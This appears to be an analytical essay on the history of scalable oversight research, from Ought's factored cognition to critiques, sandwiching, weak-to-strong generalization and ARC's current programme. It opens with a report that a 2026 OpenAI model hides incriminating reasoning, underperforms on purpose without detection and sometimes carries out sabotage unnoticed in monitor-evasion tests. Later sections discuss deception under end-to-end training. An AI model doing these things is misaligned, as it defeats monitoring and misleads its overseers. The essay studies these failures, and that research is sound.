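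### Weaker monitorability and the first steps towards safety cases

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI calls alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. It monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

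In tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

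OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its own programmers' use, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. If the flags depend on written reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. But Astra was also better at staying within its authorized scope in OpenAI's other tests, so weaker monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

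The overview does not mention decomposition, amplification or debate. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI uses any of these methods, because the overview is short and covers little about training beyond improvements in the training data and in grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's stated response to the loss of monitorability is to develop ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

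At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such arguments can soon be as rigorous for AI.

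The initial guidelines cover cleaner training data, penalties for models that exploit flaws in a task, stronger containment, tamper-proof records and live monitoring. The Indian Express notes that they apply to training, not deployment. A safety case is structured much like Ought's written arguments, with a main claim, subclaims and evidence. But its reviewers can read all of it, so it lacks the restriction that made the film-review experiment a test of factored cognition. Obfuscated arguments remain a danger if a model helps write a long case.

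Later documents extend the same approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection whose importance shifts as a model moves from research to release. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when the model's alignment is least certain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke misconduct. All of these are meant to produce evidence about the model's conduct. Iterated amplification was instead meant to give a model feedback on questions such as which of two transit plans is better.

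### From divided questions to assisted people

Research after the book-summary project kept the idea that models should help people judge other models, but simplified the help. *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) lists iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as candidates for supervising tasks beyond human judgment, and names recursive reward modelling as its main direction. It describes three kinds of assistance: chapter summaries for judging book summaries, quotations and links for checking facts, and written critiques.

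Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested model-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model on human examples to point out flaws in short summaries that answered a question about a passage. Labelers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be subtly misleading. Each critique is only the first exchange of a debate, and the labeler still reads the entire passage and summary.

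The team also compared how well a model recognizes a flawed answer with how well it explains the flaw. Even large models seemed to have knowledge of problems that their critiques left out. Assistance can therefore fail even when the model has the relevant knowledge, and dividing the question further would not necessarily make the model state it.

OpenAI later trained critics for computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people insert bugs into programs and rewarded a model for finding them. For naturally occurring mistakes in model-written code, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also invented problems, but it did so more often alone than when teamed with a person, so the person is still useful even where the model finds more bugs.

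Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), mostly at Anthropic, tested an even simpler form of help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their design, called sandwiching, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers only for scoring. The questions came from a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, and from a reading test that gave participants too little time to read the story properly.

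The participants talked with an unreliable chat assistant. On both tests, they clearly outperformed the model alone and their own unaided attempts, but did worse than experts. They could ask subquestions but were not required to, and no one else worked from only part of a question. Bowman and colleagues called the method a trivial baseline and meant it as a starting point for better ones. Its success made elaborate protocols harder to justify on such questions, because they now had to outperform an ordinary conversation.

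Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI took a different route in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They left the supervisor weak and asked how much a strong model could learn from its flawed labels. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and labelled the training data for a larger one. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

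If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered two thirds of the gap. The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, the recovered share rose to nearly 80% when a very small model supervised GPT-4 and an added training term encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers even when the weak labels disagreed. Simple training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chat answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

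Burns and colleagues point out that the comparison may make the method look better than it is. A large model may have trouble imitating a small model's errors but easily learn human errors, since its training data is full of human text. Iterated amplification instead tries to remove the errors from the labels. The two approaches can work together, as Jan Leike argued in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). Better assistance would improve the labels on questions people can judge, and the model would have to generalize to the rest.

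### Models as alignment researchers

Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, had by then shifted the goal to building a model just capable and aligned enough to advance alignment research, as he proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). People would judge the model's proposals, and the improved methods would help align the next model. This is iterative like amplification, but the model returns research results instead of answers to subquestions. The plan depends on people being able to recognize good alignment research produced by a model.

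Recent work is strongest where people can rely on a benchmark instead of their own judgment. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests while preserving its general ability.

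The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks can measure them. In scalable oversight and in finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, by contrast, they say that flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors pass. Their success therefore does not show whether automated researchers can work reliably in these areas, which matter most for Leike's plan. Judging a convincing proposal for a new oversight method might require the kind of assisted evaluation that the automated researchers were supposed to invent.

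### Where the programmes went

Ought ended its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, at first as a tool for forecasters. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said it had moved on from forecasting and made Elicit a research assistant because the harder part of a good forecast was usually the research and reasoning behind it. By then more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. Elicit became a separate company in 2023, led by Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun.

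Ought still presented the product as alignment work. It wanted Elicit to prove that a system built from steps people endorse could compete on difficult tasks, and hoped that others would adopt the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". For that to happen, decomposition had to produce a better product, but the gains in *Iterated Decomposition* came largely from helping a weak model find the right paragraph.

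When someone in the session asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, Stuhlmüller's team was at first unsure about anyone outside Elicit, then named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as people interested in it. The idea continued in separate experiments, without an organization devoted to it. Within a year, Bowman had published the study of chat assistance and contributed to Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work on faithful reasoning, and Uesato had published the comparison of process and outcome supervision.

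The group at OpenAI was small and closely connected with Ought. In its 2019 update, Ought thanked Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, who later worked on the book summaries, and Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates. William Saunders led Ought's machine learning projects before he moved to OpenAI and worked on critiques. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Barnes began the evaluation project that became METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do.

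In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever began leading OpenAI's new Superalignment team. OpenAI promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, for use over the next four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. He joined Anthropic to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

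According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. His main role now is leading ARC, whose work Wiblin calls a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices.

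### Six explanations and the evidence for them

Several factors could explain the turn away from trees of subquestions. The table separates the research programmes, whose members sometimes gave reasons, from frontier developers, whose reasons mostly have to be inferred.

| Explanation | Ought, Christiano and ARC | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks did not divide well | Documented as a difficulty, inferred as a reason to stop | Inferred |
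| Trees cost too much | Documented for Ought's change of method in 2019 | Inferred |
| Simpler assistance was enough | Inferred | Partly documented at OpenAI |
| End-to-end training gave stronger models | Documented | Inferred |
| Deception remained unsolved | Documented | Inferred |
| People changed projects | Moves documented, effects inferred | Moves documented, effects inferred |

Ought found it hard to devise good strategies, but did not conclude in 2019 that the tasks could not be divided. At the time, it expected deployed systems to use both factored generation and factored evaluation, or something that combined their strengths. Ought gave no reason when it announced that the experiments had ended, so the common inference that they had failed goes beyond what it wrote.

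The size of the trees is a firmer reason, since Ought cited it when it gave up factored generation. It is less clear whether the compute required also deterred frontier developers. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to Help Net Security. If an amplified answer took 3 to 10 calls, as in the 2018 experiments, and each call used as much compute as a direct answer, amplification would add 200% to 900%. But developers would need this extra compute only while generating training data, whereas monitoring uses compute whenever the model runs. They also devote a lot of compute to long chains of thought when these improve results. The extra compute alone would therefore not have ruled out amplification, provided that amplification brought an improvement developers could not get with less compute.

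In 2022, OpenAI explicitly chose simpler forms of assistance, such as critiques and chat. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defends the choice on the grounds that judging work is generally easier than doing it, and that a model need only be aligned well enough to help with alignment research. Neither reason is that decomposition had failed. OpenAI wrote in the same year that it knew of no solution that would keep working however capable models became. Critiques and chat assistance were enough to make progress on the tasks of the time, most of which people could still judge with some effort. No experiment has shown that such assistance is enough for tasks far beyond human judgment.

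End-to-end training, which trains a whole system on its final results instead of building it from separately supervised parts, is the best-documented alternative. In 2019, Ought wanted to use systems trained this way as long as someone could evaluate their outputs. In 2022, it called such training "ML's magic juice" and did not expect to avoid it fully, but thought that even a small reduction would help.

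Ought argued for less optimization of systems as a whole because of the risk of deception. A system trained this way on human ratings gets the same reward for faking the right intentions during training as for having them. If developers instead combine smaller parts that were not optimized together, each part has less room to hide knowledge, and people can check what it does. Questioners replied that the parts might themselves be misaligned and that a capable whole could still pursue the wrong aim. Ought answered that submodels with limited computation and narrow tasks, such as judging whether a given paragraph says there was a placebo, would be easier to align.

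That answer is reasonable for a placebo question. A question about unfamiliar physics may need a submodel nearly as capable as the system that the decomposition was meant to replace. The case for safety then depends on how small the submodels can be while the decomposed system remains competitive, and reinforcement learning successes since 2025 have made it harder to compete.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a related reason in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ARC's first technical report. They imagine a model that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine although the diamond is gone. The model may contain information about the theft, but a person who judges its actions by the picture would be deceived.

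One proposed remedy is to have AI systems help people understand the situation until those people know everything the model knows. Amplification is one way to do this. The report objects that training may discover ways of predicting the world that no practical process of human reasoning could reproduce, even with AI help. People would then reward a reassuring answer over a true one. This is the universality problem again, and the report treats it as a reason to look for another method.

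The objection comes from a deliberately strict standard, under which the researchers reject any method once they can describe a plausible case that defeats it. It shows that amplification could fail, but not how often. Such a case may matter little to developers choosing a method for next year's model, but it gave Christiano a reason to start with a different approach, because he wanted a method that would keep working as models improved.

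ARC's current programme studies the trained network directly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes the hoped-for procedure. ARC would watch a network during training, record the structure it acquires, and use this record to estimate how often the network would behave catastrophically. The estimate would come from the network's internal workings instead of a sample of its outputs, so it wouldn't depend on a catastrophe appearing in a test. Developers would then train the network to reduce the estimated risk.

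The post aims for another form of decomposition, which it describes as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. Analyzing one neuron at a time would fail, because a single neuron cannot be deceptive but many neurons together can. The pieces must therefore be independent as well as simple. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point about kind people operating the parts of a Turing machine. ARC's remedy is still largely unproven, and the post calls the work on identifying structure half-baked.

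The main text of the post gives no reason for leaving amplification. According to the post, training requires a mathematically defined account of good behaviour, even a slow and impractical one. Amplification once addressed this need, and HCH was Christiano's early candidate for defining a person's considered judgment. The approach now favoured in the post is to defer to the user's future self on hard questions, which is described there as the most neglected part of the agenda.

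**Changes of project.** Researchers' moves between organizations are documented, but their effect is hard to separate from the other explanations. A handful of people designed most of the early experiments, so a few departures could slow the programme even if its results were promising. People also leave for projects they consider better, as Christiano's reports on latent knowledge suggest. Leike's departure suggests a lack of support, though his complaint about compute concerned all his team's work, not decomposition in particular. Irving, by contrast, continued to develop recursive methods at UK AISI after leaving industry, and prover-estimator debate was one result.
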